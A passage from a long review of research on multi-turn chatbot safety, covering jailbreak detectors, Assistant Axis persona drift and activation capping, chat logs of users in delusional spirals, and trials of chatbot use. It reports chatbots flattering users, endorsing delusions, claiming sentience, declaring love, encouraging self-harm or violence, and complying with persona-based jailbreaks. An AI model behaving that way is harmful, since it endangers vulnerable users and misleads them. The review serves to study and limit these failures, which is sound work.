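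F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

The score runs from 0 to 1 and is high only if both precision and recall are high. Hu and colleagues' detector scored 0.9394 and wrongly flagged 2.8% of safe conversations. Claude Opus 4.7, the best of the other systems they tried, scored 0.8691 and wrongly flagged 5.8%.

A high score on such a test can be misleading if the safe and unsafe conversations differ in an irrelevant way. *Stateful Guardrails for Multi-Turn LLM Systems* (2026) gives the extreme example of CoSafe, an older dataset in which every unsafe session has three user messages and every safe one has a single message. A program that only counted messages would get a perfect score. Hu and colleagues guarded against this by including 278 harmless conversations of 20 or more turns. However, they generated many of the test conversations artificially, and real users may be less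 predictable.

The detector also keeps only the latest 24 messages. In a conversation as long as those Salmani and Lewis tested, it would process less than a quarter of the text. This may be enough to detect a late violation, since the most recent messages probably contain much of the evidence, but not to follow a relationship over months.

Hu and colleagues labeled a training conversation as a jailbreak if any reply contained harmful content that the user had obtained by manipulation. The detector is thus a conversation-level test C(τ) for a reply-level violation. It can help a developer stop such a reply because it doesn't need the chatbot's latest answer to make a decision. It was not trained to flag cumulative harm, because the label requires at least one harmful reply.

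### Alarms when harm is rare

Jailbreaks make up 41.7% of Hu and colleagues' test set, but they are surely much rarer in ordinary use. Suppose one conversation in 1,000 is harmful, and a detector catches 94% of harmful conversations and wrongly flags 2% of harmless ones. Out of 100,000 conversations, it would flag 94 of the 100 harmful ones and 1,998 of the 99,900 harmless ones. Only 94 of the 2,092 flagged conversations, or about 4.5%, would be harmful.

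With Hu and colleagues' recall and false-positive rate, about 3% of the alarms in the example would be right, even though precision on their test set was 95.9%. For half of the alarms to be right, the detector could wrongly flag only about one in 1,000 harmless conversations. Heavy users would notice the errors most, since someone who has 300 harmless conversations a year would set off about six false alarms.

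The detector's value therefore depends on what the company does after an alarm. If the company closed every flagged conversation, it would close about 21 harmless ones for each harmful one. If the alarm only made the chatbot more careful for a few replies, most users might lose very little.

A second check can also remove many of the false alarms. If it confirmed 90% of the true alarms and only 5% of the false ones, about 46% of the remaining alarms would be true. The two checks would probably share some mistakes, so the real gain should be smaller. Akpinar and colleagues use this approach in their detector for risky relational behavior. A lightweight classifier screens every reply, and a language model examines only the suspicious ones. On a sample of everyday chatbot conversations, this cut language model checks by 97%.

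Their detector flagged 1.5% of replies in the everyday sample and 14.9% in the delusion-linked conversations. A company could count these flags over a conversation, or over many weeks, to find users whose chatbot repeatedly claims to have feelings or presents itself as better than human friends. Such a count comes closer to a test for cumulative harm than a jailbreak detector does. But Akpinar and colleagues stress that a flag is not evidence of harm, and that someone still has to find out which patterns predict worse outcomes for users.

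### Memory across sessions and privacy

All of these detectors lose information if they start afresh with every conversation. Guo and colleagues say their benchmark doesn't cover threats that persist across sessions. The safety summaries that ChatGPT carries between conversations address part of this problem. In OpenAI's tests spanning several conversations with GPT-5.5 Instant, safe responses improved by 52% in cases of harm to others and 39% in cases of suicide and self-harm.

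The summaries scored an average of 4.93 out of 5 for relevance to safety and 4.34 for factual accuracy. The lower accuracy score is a concern because a mistaken summary could lead the model to treat someone as dangerous or suicidal in a later conversation. OpenAI reduces this risk, and protects privacy, by keeping the summaries for a limited time and using them only when they are relevant to a serious safety concern.

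Longer memory requires the company to keep more of what people write. *Innocent Panels, Hateful Stories* (2026), a paper on hateful image stories, points out that only providers with access to the full session can monitor it as it happens. Claude Fable 5 users already have to allow 30 days of data retention, according to the blogger thezvi in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*. Those logs would cover a jailbreak spread over a week, but not three months of nightly conversations with an AI companion.

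Akpinar and colleagues propose ways to make monitoring less intrusive. Their detector evaluates only the chatbot's replies, although these often repeat what the user has confided. They suggest testing detectors on artificial and previously collected conversations, so that staff don't have to read customers' chats. They also suggest that companies encrypt the results, restrict access to them and delete them once they are no longer needed.

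They add that nobody should use the flags to judge a particular user or conversation. If a company followed this advice, it could not use the flags to step in when one person's chats became worrying. It could still compare the total flags for two versions of its chatbot and decline to release the one that more often pleads with users to stay.

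## Persona drift and the Assistant Axis experiments

The detectors described so far work on text, but a developer can also measure what happens inside a model while it writes. *The Assistant Axis* (Lu, Gallagher and colleagues, 2026) does this for persona drift, a model's gradual movement away from the character its developer trained it to keep.

A language model first learns to continue all kinds of text, so it learns to imitate all kinds of speakers. Its developer then trains it to respond as one character, a helpful and harmless Assistant. Lu and colleagues found that this second stage ties the model only loosely to that character.

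### From activations to an axis

A language model processes text in a series of layers. Each layer represents every token as a list of thousands of numbers, called activations, which it computes from the previous layer's activations. The last list determines the next token. A single number in a list rarely means much by itself, but similar behavior tends to produce similar lists. Researchers can therefore treat each list as a point in space and look for directions that correspond to differences in behavior.

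Lu and colleagues found their direction in four steps:

1. They instructed a model to play 275 roles, such as editor, jester and ghost, and asked it 240 questions that different characters would answer differently. With five versions of each instruction, this gave 1,200 replies per role. They also collected 1,200 replies from the model as its ordinary self.
2. A second model labeled how fully each reply took on its role, and they discarded the replies that did not.
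3. They averaged the activations over the remaining replies, which gave a point for each role and one for the Assistant.
4. They subtracted the average of the role points from the Assistant's point. The result is the Assistant Axis, an arrow that runs from the average role to the Assistant.

A small example shows how to place a reply on this axis. Suppose activations had only two numbers, with the Assistant at (5, 4) and the average role at (2, 0). The difference is (3, 4), and shrinking it to length one gives v = (0.6, 0.8). The position of a reply with activations a is then

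a · v = 0.6a₁ + 0.8a₂

This puts the Assistant at 6.2 and the average role at 1.2. A reply with activations (4, 3) is at 4.8, still fairly close to the Assistant.

Subtracting one average from another always gives some direction, so Lu and colleagues needed evidence that the Assistant Axis matters. They left out the Assistant's point and used a standard statistical procedure to find the direction in which the roles differ most. In all three models they studied, roles like evaluator and consultant were near one end of that direction, and roles like ghost and bard were near the other. The Assistant was almost at the very end of the evaluator and consultant side, and the direction was close to the Assistant Axis.

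The axis influences a model's behavior as well as tracking it. The researchers showed this by pushing the activations along the axis while the model was writing. When they told Qwen 3 32B to act as a debugger and asked its name, it normally said it was Qwen. When pushed away from the Assistant, it said it was Alex Carter, a software developer with over a decade of experience. Pushing models toward the Assistant made them less likely to comply when a user assigned them a villainous role and asked for something harmful.

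### Where the models drifted

Lu and colleagues then tested three open-weight models (Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B) in long conversations, with Kimi K2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 each simulating the user. The conversations covered coding, writing, therapy-like talk and philosophical talk about AI. Each pairing produced 100 conversations of up to 15 turns on each subject, about 3,600 in total. None of the simulated users was attempting a jailbreak.

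Coding conversations kept all three models (Qwen, Llama and Gemma) close to the Assistant persona. Therapy-like and philosophical conversations moved all three away from it, whichever model played the user. Llama drifted most in conversations about AI's inner life and was steadiest in writing tasks. Gemma also drifted somewhat in writing tasks, probably because users asked it for particular creative voices.

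A model's position on the Assistant Axis seems to depend mostly on what the user has just written. The results therefore only partly fit the word "drift", which suggests that a model moves further away the longer it talks. Lu and colleagues tried to predict a reply's position from the meaning of the user's latest message alone. This explained between 53% and 77% of the variation in position, but only about 10% of the variation in how far the model had moved since its previous reply. In one conversation, a user had Qwen play a broker of insider information and then asked ordinary practical questions. Answering them moved Qwen back toward the Assistant. It had complied with the earlier harmful requests, but it refused the next one about half the time.

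This makes drift easier to reverse than the word implies, at least if the user changes the subject. But a person who writes in distress every night doesn't, so they may be talking to the drifted model most of the time.

### Drift without harm

Moving away from the Assistant is not harmful in itself. For example, a model that plays a pirate for a child's birthday has moved a long way along the axis without putting anyone at risk.

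Lu and colleagues tested how often distance from the Assistant leads to harm. They opened 2,750 conversations by giving the model a role and an innocent question, then followed each opening with 440 different harmful questions. The position of the first reply correlated with the share of harmful answers at between 0.39 and 0.52, so it accounted for about 15% to 27% of the variation. Models close to the Assistant very rarely gave harmful answers. For models far from the Assistant, the share of harmful answers depended heavily on the role. The demon gave more harmful answers than the angel, though both are about equally distant from the Assistant.

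These correlations come from two-turn conversations in which the user assigned a role, so they don't show how often a model that drifts during a therapy-like conversation then harms the user. Lu and colleagues offer only a few case studies of such harm. In one, a simulated user became attached to Llama, which was cautious at first, then claimed a special bond, and finally endorsed the user's wish to leave the world behind. In another, Qwen told an increasingly isolated user "I will be with you forever" and missed a possible allusion to suicide. In a third, Qwen encouraged a user who believed they were awakening its consciousness, even after the user mentioned that their family was worried.

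A reply-level rule against encouraging suicide covers Llama's last reply. A context-aware rule could reject Qwen's promise, since the user had just said they would never talk to anyone else. But earlier in that conversation Qwen had offered to always listen without judgment, which most reviewers would pass. In the Llama conversation, the model's position on the Assistant Axis fell slowly before the worst reply came, so monitoring its activations might have given a warning that no single message did. Three or four chosen examples can't show how often such monitoring would give false warnings.

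Other models change their manner without any apparent danger. *ContextEcho* (Ding, Yu and colleagues, 2026) found that a model that normally says it has no preferences may name Python as its favorite programming language after a long coding session. A regulator that treated every such change as a safety failure would waste a lot of effort.

### Limiting activations along the axis

Lu and colleagues call their intervention activation capping. They choose a minimum position k, and whenever the activations fall below it, they add just enough of v to bring them back:

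new a = a + v × max(0, k − a · v)

In the two-number example, suppose k is 5.5. The reply at 4.8 is 0.7 too low, so its activations change from (4, 3) to (4.42, 3.56), which raises it to 5.5. A reply at 6 doesn't change. Anthropic, where several of the researchers work, says that constantly pushing a model toward the Assistant could damage its abilities, whereas a cap leaves most behavior unchanged.

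Capping had to cover several layers. The best settings capped 8 of Qwen's 64 layers and 16 of Llama's 80, with the minimum set close to the average for ordinary Assistant replies. Lu and colleagues tested these settings on 1,100 persona-based jailbreaks, prompts that assign the model a character likely to comply with a harmful request. Harmful replies fell by nearly 60%, or by roughly 50% according to Anthropic's summary. Scores on tests of instruction following, general knowledge, mathematics and emotional intelligence did not fall overall. The paper reports no capping results for Gemma.

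Without a cap, these jailbreaks produced harmful replies 65% to 88% of the time, depending on the model. A 60% reduction would still leave a high rate, about 26% to 35%. Lu and colleagues also chose the settings that did best on these tests, so the effect on new prompts may be smaller. None of the four ability tests covers fiction, where a good reply may need a voice very different from the Assistant's.

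There is less evidence on drift during ordinary conversation. Lu and colleagues replayed the case studies with the same user messages and a capped model. Qwen still comforted the isolated user but suggested contact with other people, and Llama recognized the suicidal messages as signs of serious distress. These replies were better, but a real user might have responded to them differently, so the replays don't show whether the outcomes would have improved.

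Activation capping is a design measure because it restricts the activations from which the model computes its replies. It applies at every token, including in conversations where nothing is wrong. A developer could comply with all 14 of Llama Guard's content categories without looking at an activation.

However, a cap can prevent only harm that comes from the model drifting out of its Assistant persona. It won't help a lonely person who comes to depend on kind, sensible replies from a model that stays in that persona throughout.

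### Drift from an instruction and drift from a default

Earlier research studied how well chatbots keep to an instruction. In *Measuring and Controlling Instruction (In)Stability in Language Model Dialogs*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) had two copies of LLaMA2-chat-70B talk to each other under different instructions, such as always replying in French. Over eight rounds, the copy they tested followed its own instruction less and less and began to follow its partner's.

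They suspected that the drift came from changes in attention, the weight a model gives to each earlier token when it chooses the next one. In a smaller model from the same family, the share of attention on the opening instruction dropped sharply from one turn to the next. They showed that this decay accompanies drift, and proposed a method that restores some of the lost attention. But the decay can't fully explain the drift on the Assistant Axis, because Lu and colleagues gave their models no opening instruction in the long conversations. Those models moved away from a character they had learned in training.

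The other speaker can also affect how a model drifts. In *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations*, Ko and Geiping (2026) ran 20-turn debates between models on 20 controversial topics. When copies of one model debated each other, they ended up with a style typical of that model, whatever the topic. When different models debated, some shifted their partners toward their own style more than others did. Claude Haiku 4.5 had a strong influence on its partners, while GPT-4.1 nano was easily influenced. A person who talks to an AI companion for months might shift its style in a similar way, but these debates included no humans.

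Developers can also counter drift with prompts. Leins, Haase and colleagues (2026), in *Prompting Against Persona Drift*, had four models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5, play a student with ADHD in 1,200 conversations of 28 turns. Judges scored the student's symptoms from 0 to 54. Without any intervention, the average score fell from 27.5 to 7.6, so the student had nearly lost the traits that defined the role. The table shows how much each kind of prompt slowed the decline after the first two checkpoints:

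| Prompt during the conversation | Reduction in the rate of drift |
|---|---|
| Two-sentence reminder of the role | 22–27% |
| Full description of the role again | 35–38% |
| New instruction about the specific behaviors that had changed | 87% |

None of them stopped the drift completely. Sending a prompt only when a monitor detected drift worked no better overall than sending the same prompt on a fixed schedule, so monitoring was useful mainly for identifying what to correct.

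The ADHD student probably drifted back toward the models' default manner, in the opposite direction from Llama when it claimed a special bond. If a company instructs a companion chatbot to play a jealous boyfriend, drift might make it safer, and a prompt that keeps it in character might make it worse. A duty to "prevent persona drift" would therefore have to specify which character the model should keep. An Assistant Axis cap keeps the model close to the Assistant, which a company that sells romantic companions may not want.

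### Real people and newer models

Simulated users are an obvious weakness of the Assistant Axis experiments. Lu and colleagues checked the transcripts by hand and used three different simulators, but they acknowledge that the conversations may not be fully realistic. They instructed the simulated users to keep the conversation going, whereas a real person might log off or come back the next day in a better mood.

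Other data supports the general pattern only loosely. *Voice-Based Conversational Agents as AI Care Assistants* (2026) analyzes 449 sessions designed for older adults and counts a reply as drift if it departs from the session's plan. In five of six session types, drift was rare at the start and most common in the later middle of the session. In sessions on physical wellness, it rose from 3% of replies to a peak of 38%. In sessions on social wellness, it never exceeded 11%, so personal subjects did not produce the most drift by this definition.

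Ding and colleagues used 57 real working sessions, mostly coding, donated by 29 people. They copied each session at several points, asked the model an unrelated question, and had a judge model score from 0 to 3 how much the answer sounded like a standard assistant. They compared this with the score after meaningless filler of the same length. When they tested one long session on 23 models, 17 scored at least 0.30 lower after the real history than after the filler.

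This seems to contradict Lu and colleagues, whose models stayed close to the Assistant while coding, but the two measurements differ. A model may write code in its usual character and still answer a personal question more freely afterwards. Ding and colleagues also found that the change came early in a session and did not build up, which again suggests that content matters more than length.

A stronger objection is that better models have replaced Gemma 2, Qwen 3 and Llama 3.3. None of the three was a frontier model even in January 2026, and Lu and colleagues ran them without the step-by-step reasoning that newer models use. In September 2026, Ding and colleagues added three recent models to their study. Claude Opus 5 still changed its manner a lot, with its score falling by 1.20, but the score fell by only 0.16 for Claude Fable 5.1 and by almost nothing for GPT-6. These results measure tone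 in working sessions, so they don't show whether Opus 5 would encourage a lonely user to withdraw from other people, or whether its activations have moved along an Assistant Axis.

### A drift limit as an oversight requirement

A regulator could use the axis to set a testable limit. Because the raw numbers differ between models, it would first need a common scale, for example with the average role at 0 and the Assistant at 1. In the two-number example, the reply at 4.8 would score (4.8 − 1.2) / (6.2 − 1.2) = 0.72. The rule might then require that no more than 5% of replies score below 0.7 in a standard set of long conversations with distressed users.

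The regulator would have to fix the procedure as well as the number, because a developer who could choose the roles might choose ones that give a flattering result. *Many Are My Names* (2026) uses a similar axis only as a measuring scale, not as the one true Assistant direction. The score also doesn't identify which character has replaced the Assistant, as *Social Priors* (2026) points out, so the angel and the demon could score the same.

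A developer could also raise the score without improving the model. After a coding session, Ding and colleagues pushed Qwen 3 32B back toward the Assistant end of the axis. Its position recovered, but its answers did not sound more like an assistant's. They changed only one layer, and Lu and colleagues had already found that capping needs several, so the result doesn't refute capping, but it does mean that a drift limit should come with a test of what the model writes.

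Anyone with enough computing power can measure the axis in an open-weight model, and Lu and colleagues have published their code. For a closed model such as Claude or GPT-6, only the developer, or an auditor given access by the developer, can measure it. The auditor could supply the test conversations and supervise the company as it runs them, without taking a copy of the weights. It would still need assurance that the tested model is the one the company sells.

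Outsiders without such access can test behavior through the public interfaces that companies sell to software developers, as Ding and colleagues did for their main comparison. The main weakness of this method is that the results can depend on which model judges them. When five judge models scored the same kind of test on Claude Sonnet 5, they disagreed about whether the average change was up or down, so a regulator could rely on the method for a large change like that of Opus 5 but not for a small one. Testing the underlying model alone would also miss the effects of any instructions and memory that a companion app adds.

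Users are poorly placed to judge a chatbot's traits. Karny, Baez and Pataranutaporn (2026), in *Surfacing Neural Activations Over Multi-Turn Conversation Improves User Calibration*, had 246 people rate a chatbot's traits, such as empathy and flattery, and compared the ratings with scores from its activations. In the first session, nobody saw the scores, and the ratings were less accurate after ten minutes of chatting than before. In the second session, people who saw the scores live rated the chatbot more accurately, while those who still couldn't see them ended the study more confident in their ability to predict the chatbot.

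The comparison assumes that the activation scores are right, which is debatable. One participant called the chatbot "very kind and empathetic" after reading its supportive replies, but its empathy score was negative throughout. Karny and colleagues count this as the participant's error. A regulator, however, would want evidence that such a score predicts something that matters to users before writing it into a rule.

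## Chat logs from users who reported psychological harm

*Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Mehta and colleagues, 2026) studied chat logs from 19 real people, unlike the drift experiments, which used simulated users. All 19 had suffered psychological harm, by their own account or their family's. In a delusional spiral, a user and a chatbot encourage each other in beliefs that have lost touch with reality. One participant came to believe they had invented faster-than-light travel, another planned a wedding with a character the chatbot was playing, and one died by suicide.

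### Collecting and labeling the logs

Some participants uploaded their logs through a survey that Moore and colleagues advertised between September 2025 and January 2026. Others came through the Human Line Project, a nonprofit for people emotionally harmed by AI, and journalists referred some whose stories they had investigated. The researchers dropped logs that were hard to read, were not in English, or showed no evidence of delusions.

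The remaining logs contain 391,562 messages in 4,761 conversations. One person accounts for 31% of the messages, while the smallest log has 125. Where the logs identified the model, it was OpenAI's GPT-4o in 81% of cases and GPT-5 in 12%.

After reading samples of the logs, the researchers wrote 53 codes for things that users and chatbots did, and later cut the list to 28. Each code has a definition and examples of what does and doesn't count. The codes cover sycophancy (flattery and excessive agreement), romantic or friendly attachment, delusional content, users' mental health, and self-harm or violence. Google's Gemini 3 Flash then read every message together with the three before it, and scored how well each code fitted the message from 0 to 10. Most codes counted as present at a score of 7 or higher, and codes about harm at 9 or higher. This method is c(r | h) with a history of only three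 messages, applied to both sides of the conversation.

To check Gemini's labels, the researchers had three people judge each of 20 messages per code, half of which Gemini had flagged. Gemini agreed with the majority 77.9% of the time. Kappa, a measure of agreement where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, was 0.57 between Gemini and the majority and 0.61 among the people.

Most of Gemini's errors were false alarms. A majority of the human annotators confirmed only 183 of its 299 positive labels, and Gemini missed only eight cases that they marked positive. Many of the paper's rates are therefore probably too high, though accuracy varied widely between codes. Annotators confirmed 13 of 14 labels for claims of sentience, but only 4 of 13 for telling users that they or their ideas had grand significance.

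### What the chatbots wrote

The table gives the share of chatbot messages with each behavior, averaged over the 19 participants:

| Behavior | Share of chatbot messages |
|---|---|
| Praises, encourages or reassures the user | 65% |
| Ascribes grand significance to the user or their ideas | 37.5% |
| Endorses a delusion | 29% |
| Claims or implies that it is sentient | 21% |
| Expresses romantic interest | 9% |
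| Claims a unique connection with the user | 8% |

Users endorsed delusions in 15.5% of their own messages, about half as often as the chatbots did. The researchers didn't label ordinary users' logs for comparison, so the 65% rate of praise may be typical of GPT-4o rather than specific to conversations that spiraled. Several codes cover behavior that is harmless in most conversations, such as summarizing what the user has just written.

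The replies to people in crisis are more plainly bad. The researchers read every user message that Gemini had flagged for suicidal or violent thoughts, and confirmed 69 of the first kind and 82 of the second. After suicidal messages, the chatbot acknowledged the user's feelings in 66.2% of cases and discouraged self-harm or pointed to outside help in 56.4%. In 9.9% it encouraged or facilitated self-harm. After violent messages, it discouraged violence in 16.7% of cases and encouraged it in 33.3%. (One passage of the paper gives 17% for encouragement, probably by confusion with the figure for discouragement. Moore and colleagues use 33.3% in their later summary.)

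These percentages are uncertain. Only two of the 19 participants sent five or more violent messages, so a few conversations may dominate the result. The researchers also checked only a sample of the chatbots' replies, and confirmed three of Gemini's ten labels for encouraging violence and three of its ten for encouraging self-harm.

Llama Guard's categories for violent crime and self-harm already cover replies that encourage either, but not the roughly 44% of cases in which the chatbot didn't try to discourage self-harm. A sympathetic reply that doesn't mention help contains nothing forbidden, so a rule covering it would have to specify what a reply to a suicidal message must include.

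### Longer conversations and the question of cause

Moore and colleagues also tested which behaviors go with longer conversations. For each code they fitted the equation

log(Lₜ) = β₀ + β₁Xₜ + β₂Fₜ + εₜ

Here Lₜ is the number of messages still to come after message t, Xₜ is 1 if message t has the code and 0 if not, Fₜ is the fraction of the conversation already completed, and εₜ is the error. If β₁ is 0.7, the ratio e^β₁ is about 2, so a conversation with the behavior has about twice as many messages left as one without it at the same relative position.

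Conversations were more than twice as long when either the user or the chatbot expressed romantic interest. They also ran longer when the chatbot claimed sentience (apparently by more than 50%), misrepresented its abilities or ascribed grand significance to the user.

The equation can't show whether declarations of love keep people talking, because it holds fixed each message's relative position in its conversation. At the halfway point, a 200-message conversation has 100 messages left and a 40-message conversation has 20. The equation therefore mostly measures whether romantic messages occur in long conversations, which could be true even if the messages don't prolong conversations. Perhaps people only become romantic once they have talked for hours.

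Differences between people could produce the same result. Among participants who submitted more than one conversation, each person's median conversation length ranged from 6 to 196 messages. If people who like long conversations also treat the chatbot as a lover, romantic talk and long conversations will go together even if neither affects the other. Moore and colleagues widened their error margins to allow for repeated messages from the same person, but their equation doesn't compare each person with themselves. They call their results correlations, and say romantic talk could promote heavy use or result from it.

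In *The Dynamics of Delusion*, Mehta, Moore and colleagues (2026) looked for better evidence by analysing the order of messages in logs from the same project. In their model, each delusional message makes later ones more likely, and this influence fades with every turn. The model fitted the logs much better when it allowed chatbots to influence users than when it assumed chatbots only echo them. Users strongly affected the chatbot's next reply, but this effect halved in less than half a turn. The chatbot's influence on its own later messages took about two and a half turns to halve, and on average it roughly tripled the odds of another delusional message. Mehta and colleagues warn that these results do not prove cause. For example, a run of sleepless nights could make a user's messages more delusional independently of the chatbot.

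*DelusionEval* (Moore, Mock and colleagues, 2026) is an experiment in which newer models replied to messages from 18 of these users, with more or less of the earlier conversation in view. With 350 extra messages from the earlier conversation, the models failed to discourage self-harm after a user expressed suicidal thoughts 41.1% of the time, up from 30.0%. Every 100 extra messages raised the share of replies with romantic or friendly attachment by about six percentage points and the share with delusional content by about four. Sycophancy showed no clear change.

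A longer history seems to make some replies worse, but the extra messages came from troubled conversations, and 350 messages about gardening might not have the same effect. Only long conversations could supply that much history, so the rates with and without it may also come from somewhat different conversations. Because each model wrote single replies that no user read, the experiment can't show whether worse replies keep people talking or harm them.

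### One pattern under three kinds of rule

Moore and colleagues found that after a user sent a romantic message, the odds that the chatbot would express romantic interest within the next three messages were 7.4 times the usual odds, and the odds that it would claim or imply sentience were 3.9 times. One participant grew attached to a recurring character while writing a screenplay, had the chatbot play that character, and developed romantic feelings after it wrote love letters.

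In an invented conversation with a similar course, a user asks for help with a screenplay in message 1, and the chatbot writes a love letter from one character to another in message 20. In message 61, the user says they have fallen in love with the chatbot. It replies in message 62 that it loves them too, and in message 64 that its feelings are real. Every later reply repeats one of these claims.

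| Rule | Where it first acts |
|---|---|
| Llama Guard's 14 categories | Nowhere, unless a reply contains erotica |
| Reply-level ban on declarations of love, without history | Message 20, by mistake |
| Reply-level ban on the chatbot declaring love or claiming sentience, with history | Message 62 |
| Conversation-level rule that flags such claims in five of the last ten replies | Message 70 |
| Design duty to train and test the model against such claims | Before message 1 |

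When the reply-level rule is given the conversation history, it is the quickest of the rules that read the conversation. This pattern is easy for it to catch because each step is a sentence that a company could forbid. Moore and colleagues recommend similar restrictions, arguing that general-purpose chatbots shouldn't misrepresent their sentience or express romantic or platonic interest in users.

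The platonic part of that recommendation would be hard to enforce. When the researchers judged whether a chatbot's message expressed friendly attachment, they agreed barely more often than chance would predict (a kappa of 0.11, compared with 0.79 for claims of sentience). If they can't agree on what their own definition covers, a developer would struggle to train a model to avoid friendly attachment, and might end up with one that is cold to everyone.

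The conversation-level rule acts eight messages later but allows a single affectionate joke. Like the jailbreak detectors, it starts again with each conversation. The median conversation in the logs had 14 messages, or about seven replies, so many would end before the count reached five. One participant had the chatbot write a message meant to preserve its personality, then pasted it into conversation after conversation. The count would restart each time, whereas the reply-level ban could act on the first declaration.

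A design duty takes effect earliest, since it changes what the model is likely to write in message 62. *DelusionEval* could serve as one of the tests before release. On the same histories, GPT-4o showed romantic or friendly attachment in 36.0% of replies and GPT-5.4 in 11.1%, so developers can reduce this behavior a lot. They don't do so reliably, though. Among Anthropic's models, the rate was 13.6% for the small Claude Haiku 4.5 and 27.0% for the larger Claude Opus 4.7. Even at 11.1%, a company would want to check replies to catch the remaining declarations of attachment.

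None of the bans would prevent the user from falling in love in message 61. By then the user and the chatbot had exchanged 60 messages of ordinary creative work, and a reviewer with the full history would have approved every reply. To address that stage of the conversation, a company would have to study how long collaborative fiction affects its users, and perhaps change how the chatbot plays a recurring character. The chat log alone gives little help with these product questions.

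### How rare such patterns are in ordinary use

In *Who's in Charge?* (2026), Sharma, McCain and colleagues analyzed 1.5 million conversations from one week of December 2025 on Claude.ai, Anthropic's consumer chatbot service. They looked for the potential to disempower users by distorting their beliefs about reality, replacing their value judgments, or taking over decisions that should reflect their values. Claude Haiku 4.5 filtered out irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones. Claude Opus 4.5 then rated the rest from "none" to "severe". Confirming a user's delusion about a government plot, for example, counts as severe.

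Severe cases were rare. Anthropic estimates that about 1 conversation in 1,300 had severe potential to distort the user's beliefs, 1 in 2,100 their value judgments and 1 in 6,000 their actions. Severe emotional attachment to the chatbot appeared in about 1 in 1,200. About 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle showed moderate or severe potential for disempowerment, compared with less than 1% of those on software development. If Claude's rate applied, a service with 100 million conversations a day would still have about 76,000 a day with severe potential to distort beliefs.

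The ratings are approximate. Sharma and colleagues report that over 95% of Opus's ratings were within one level of a human's. On a four-level scale that is a lenient standard, because a classifier that rated every moderate case as severe would still meet it.

Some conversations showed signs of actual harm, not only the potential for it. In 0.048% of conversations, the user appeared to have adopted a false belief, sometimes with consequences such as a broken relationship or a financial loss. In another 0.018%, the user had apparently acted against their own values, often by sending a message that Claude had drafted and then regretting it. These rates are probably too low, because someone who regrets following a chatbot's advice may never return to say so.

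In most of the study's conversations that risked distorting beliefs, the problem grew as the user built on each confirmation. In most conversations where the risk was to value judgments or actions, the problem stayed at a similar level. Reading the whole transcript, rather than checking each reply separately, therefore seems most useful for catching distorted beliefs. Anthropic acknowledges that its safeguards worked mainly on individual exchanges and may miss patterns that emerge over time.

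Sharma and colleagues had to judge each conversation by itself, so they couldn't tell whether 1,000 severe conversations came from 1,000 people or from ten people with a hundred each. If a few people account for most of the cases, a company could do a lot of good by finding and helping them, but if the cases are spread across many people, it would do better to change the model.

### Why the two samples can't be combined

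It would be useful to know how likely a user is to come to harm after a chatbot claims to be sentient. The logs answer a different question: how often chatbots claimed sentience to people who came to harm. They did so in 18 of the 19 logs, or 95%. Bayes' rule connects the two:

P(harm | claim) = P(claim | harm) × P(harm) / P(claim)

Suppose that 1 user in 10,000 comes to harm, and that chatbots claimed sentience to 95% of those harmed. If chatbots also claim sentience to 95% of all users, the risk for users who receive the claim is still 1 in 10,000, so the claim doesn't help predict harm. If only 20% of all users receive the claim, their risk is about 1 in 2,100, and if only 2% do, it is about 1 in 210. The logs are consistent with all three rates because Moore and colleagues have no data on users who weren't harmed.

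Sharma and colleagues' study doesn't supply the missing number because it covers a different company's models, uses different definitions, and counts conversations rather than people, who are the unit in the logs. It includes all kinds of users but rarely shows what happened to them. The logs and the transcripts that plaintiffs quote in lawsuits come with known bad outcomes, but only because people selected them for those outcomes.

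*Delusions and Harms Associated with AI Chatbot Use* (2026) collects 185 first-hand and second-hand reports, 102 of which the researchers rated as showing delusions. Yang, Schoenwald and colleagues (2026) interviewed nine users for *AI-Induced Delusional Spirals*. Both papers give a fuller picture of what these cases look like, but every report in them comes from someone who already suspected harm, so more reports of the same kind wouldn't help much.

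People who don't suspect they were harmed are missing from the sample, and they may be worse off than those who do. Claude users who seemed to have acted on false beliefs mostly kept believing them, and rated their conversations more favorably than average. Someone who still holds such beliefs has no reason to answer a survey about harm, so the 19 participants probably overrepresent people who recovered enough to see what had happened, or whose families recognized it.

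Selection also affects comparisons between models. For *DelusionEval*, Moore and colleagues chose stretches of conversation because the chatbot had behaved badly in them. Delusional behavior appeared in 86.2% of the original replies, most of which GPT-4o had written, but in only 50.3% when they ran GPT-4o again on the same histories. A model that behaves badly some of the time will look better on a second try if researchers picked the first for being bad. The rerun also lacked the real product's memory and hidden instructions, which may explain some of the gap. GPT-5.4 scored 15.6%, 71 percentage points lower than the original replies. About half of that drop also appeared when GPT-4o was rerun, so the fair comparison is between GPT-5.4 and the rerun, a difference of 35 points.

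A better study would match each harmed user with several people who used the same model just as heavily but were not harmed, then label all the logs without knowing which users were harmed. If claims of sentience were much more common in the harmed users' logs, the case for banning them would be stronger, though only random assignment could rule out differences between users as the explanation. Only the companies now have the logs for this. Moore and colleagues ask them to share anonymized data on harmful episodes with independent researchers, including borderline cases in which nobody reported harm.

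## Trials of weeks of chatbot use

Several research groups have randomly assigned people to use different chatbots or none. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports one of the first large trials, a joint project of the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI. In the trial, 981 participants talked to ChatGPT (GPT-4o) for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. Most of these conversations probably contained nothing that a content rule would forbid, so the trial comes close to testing whether replies that such rules allow can change people.

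### Four weeks with ChatGPT

Fang and colleagues randomly assigned participants to nine groups, one for each combination of three chatbot modes and three conversation types. Participants used text, a neutral voice with a professional manner, or a more expressive, engaging voice. They talked about anything they liked, a daily personal prompt (such as what they were most grateful for), or a daily non-personal prompt (such as how historical events shaped technology).

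Questionnaires measured loneliness, socializing with real people, emotional dependence (distress at separation from the chatbot and a feeling of needing it) and problematic use (compulsive use with bad consequences). The table gives the paper's coefficients for end-of-trial scores, adjusted for starting scores. A dash means the paper reports no clear difference.

| Comparison | Loneliness | Socializing | Dependence | Problematic use |
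|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral voice instead of text (assigned) | −0.04 | – | −0.07 | −0.03 |
| Engaging voice instead of text (assigned) | −0.03 | – | −0.11 | −0.04 |
| Personal instead of open-ended topics (assigned) | +0.03 | – | −0.06 | −0.03 |
| More time per day (self-chosen) | +0.03 | −0.05 | +0.10 | +0.04 |

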